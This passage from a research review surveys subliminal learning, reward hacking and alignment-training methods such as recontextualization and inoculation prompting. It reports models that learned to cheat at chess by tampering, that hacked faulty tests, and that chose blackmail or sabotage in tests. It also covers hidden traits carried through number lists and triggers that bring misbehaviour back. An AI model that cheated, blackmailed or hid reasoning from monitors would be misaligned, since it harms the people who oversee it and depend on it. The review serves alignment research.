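which cannot be negative. The step therefore never takes the student further from the teacher, whatever the training data are about. A student that started from a different model has a different J, so the guarantee no longer holds. Even with a shared start, the calculation concerns all the weights together and does not guarantee that any particular trait will become stronger.

Experiments support the condition that the student and teacher share a starting model. *Beyond Owls*, by Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), describes a teacher trained to count letters in a list of words. Training on the teacher's answers to unrelated requests raised the counting accuracy of a student with the same starting model from 27.3 to 59.8 percent. A student from a different model family scored 9.5 percent, compared with 9.3 percent for a control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering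 Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that animal preferences did not transfer between two other model families in either direction.

Azarbal and colleagues think their result is not purely subliminal, because GPT-4o-mini's solutions also affected the other models, which subliminal learning alone should not do. But the effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini itself, so subliminal learning may have added to it there.

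### How robust is subliminal learning?

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, confirmed the effect in two small models, Qwen and Gemma, but found almost none in a third, Ministral. Preferences for politicians tended to transfer more strongly than preferences for animals. In the most extreme case, a Qwen student trained on number lists from a teacher that loved Donald Trump named Trump in about 78 percent of answers, compared with 0.06 percent for a control. Yet students named some animals, including elephants and dogs, less often after training on numbers from teachers that loved them. A simple classifier could barely distinguish a panda-loving teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, so a filter would have had little to work with.

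Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to a model's weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. Subliminal learning was strongest when this addition was of medium size, and it disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given at the start of a conversation. One student model mentioned wolves in 50 percent of its answers when the test used the same system prompt as training, but in 13 percent when the test had no system prompt.

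More complex behaviour can also transfer. Dubiński and colleagues made a teacher cheat at chess by adding a fixed set of numbers to its internal state, much as Karvonen did with his skill vector. The model could win only by tampering with the game. Students trained on the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, up from 10.9 percent before training, and controls did not cheat more than the original model. These students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each token, which carry more information than the numbers alone. They also used LoRA, so the result does not rule out Nief and colleagues' objection.

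A trait can even pass through scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had student models write lists of invented syllables or numbers, which a judge model with a favourite animal then scored. The students never saw any text from the judge. In 17 of 46 usable versions of the experiment, the student's preference shifted towards the judge's animal, relative to a student whose judge preferred a different one. Kim and Choi trace the shift to a covariance between the judge's scores and how much learning to write the scored texts also makes the student favour the animal. The shifts were very small, typically changing the relative probability of two animal names by about 7 percent. Still, the result suggests that a model that scores other models' answers can pass on preferences unrelated to quality.

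### Filtering the reasoning as well

The obvious response is to filter the reasoning as well as the answers, which in the perfect-labels experiment would mean keeping only solutions whose reasoning did not mention the tests. Azarbal predicted that halving such mentions would reduce the effect by about 40 percent in GPT-4o-mini and 70 percent in the other models, but did not report testing this prediction.

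Such a filter would also discard useful reasoning. A model that notices a wrong test and says so has done what a good programmer should, but a rule against mentioning tests would reject its solution. A filter that judged intentions could keep the solution, but it would rely on models writing their intentions down. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Filtering by meaning also cannot remove the meaningless patterns that cause subliminal learning.

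### Changing the instructions shown in training

In a procedure that Azarbal and colleagues call recontextualization, a model produces answers under one set of instructions and then trains on them as if it had been given another. In their experiment, only the original instructions encouraged cheating, and the training made the model cheat more. Designers can also ask for good conduct when they sample the answers and leave that request out of training, so that the model learns to behave well without being asked.

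Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, used this version on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. Their tests offered the model an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmail, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. The model chose the unethical option 22 percent of the time. The researchers generated similar scenarios and trained the model on about 10,000 of its own responses, keeping only those that avoided the unethical option. This training reduced the rate only to 15 percent. When they sampled the responses with added instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training, the rate fell to about 3 percent. Every response had passed the filter in both cases, so the further drop came from differences that the filter did not test for.

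Inoculation prompting changes the training instructions for a different purpose, to handle data containing bad behaviour that the designer cannot remove. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for that behaviour to the training prompts. For example, if some programs in the data work only on the given test cases, the prompt asks for such programs. The designer leaves the request out when the model is used. Wichers and colleagues report that this prevents models from learning the bad behaviour without much loss of ability, and that it works better with prompts that more strongly elicit the behaviour before training.

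One reason may be that training changes a model most when the model gave the training answer a low probability. If a model would cheat with probability 0.05 when given a plain prompt, a cheating example has a loss of −log 0.05, or 3.0. If asking for a cheat raises the probability to 0.5, the loss is only 0.7, and the example changes the model less. The perfect-labels experiment fits this account, since training on cheating solutions increased cheating less when the instruction to pass the tests stayed in the prompt.

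Inoculation is a form of conditioning in which a request for the bad behaviour takes the place of a low skill score. The model may therefore keep the behaviour and show it when something in its input resembles the request. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The resulting models still misbehaved under several other system prompts, including a harmless one. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) likewise warns that restoring the original phrase, or a close paraphrase, can bring the behaviour back. It proposes training the model further to answer prompts containing the phrase as it would answer them without it.

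### Training on reasons

Kutasov and colleagues attribute much of their improvement to the reasoning in the responses. Claude often just ignored the chance to misbehave, but with the added instructions it was more likely to discuss its ethical obligations. In the perfect-labels experiment, by contrast, honest programs came with reasoning about how to pass the tests.

However, the comparison does not separate the effect of the reasons from that of the changed instructions. The researchers also mention that putting an instruction to be ruthless before well-behaved responses during training lowered misbehaviour further. This is presumably because the instruction made the good conduct more surprising. The instructions shown in training therefore also affect misbehaviour, even when the responses are good.

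Their other experiments give better evidence that teaching reasons helps. One trained Claude on conversations in which it advised users facing ethical dilemmas. Claude had no opportunity to misbehave in these conversations, so they could not simply teach it to turn down such opportunities. Yet 3 million tokens of advice reduced the rate of misbehavior to about 1 percent, as well as about 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the test did. In the last step of preparing the advice, Claude had rewritten each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without this step, the rate was 19 percent.

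The team also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. The stories described the characters' reasons as well as their actions. With a large set of both, the rate of blackmail in one test fell from 65 to 19 percent. Improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

In December 2026, seven months after these results, Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues had seen this problem when training directly on scenarios like their test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained this way, had a blackmail rate near zero, but in situations very unlike those scenarios it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, whose training used the newer methods. The advice data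 also improved results on separate automated audits. Training on reasons therefore seems to generalise better than training on good actions alone, but judging by Lindsey's assessment, it has not solved the problem.

Kutasov and colleagues also used older, mostly smaller models and tested them on fictional dilemmas. They do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in tasks that reward cheating. They did not try the methods on programming problems with a faulty test, where one could measure directly whether honest solutions with better reasons still teach a model to cheat.
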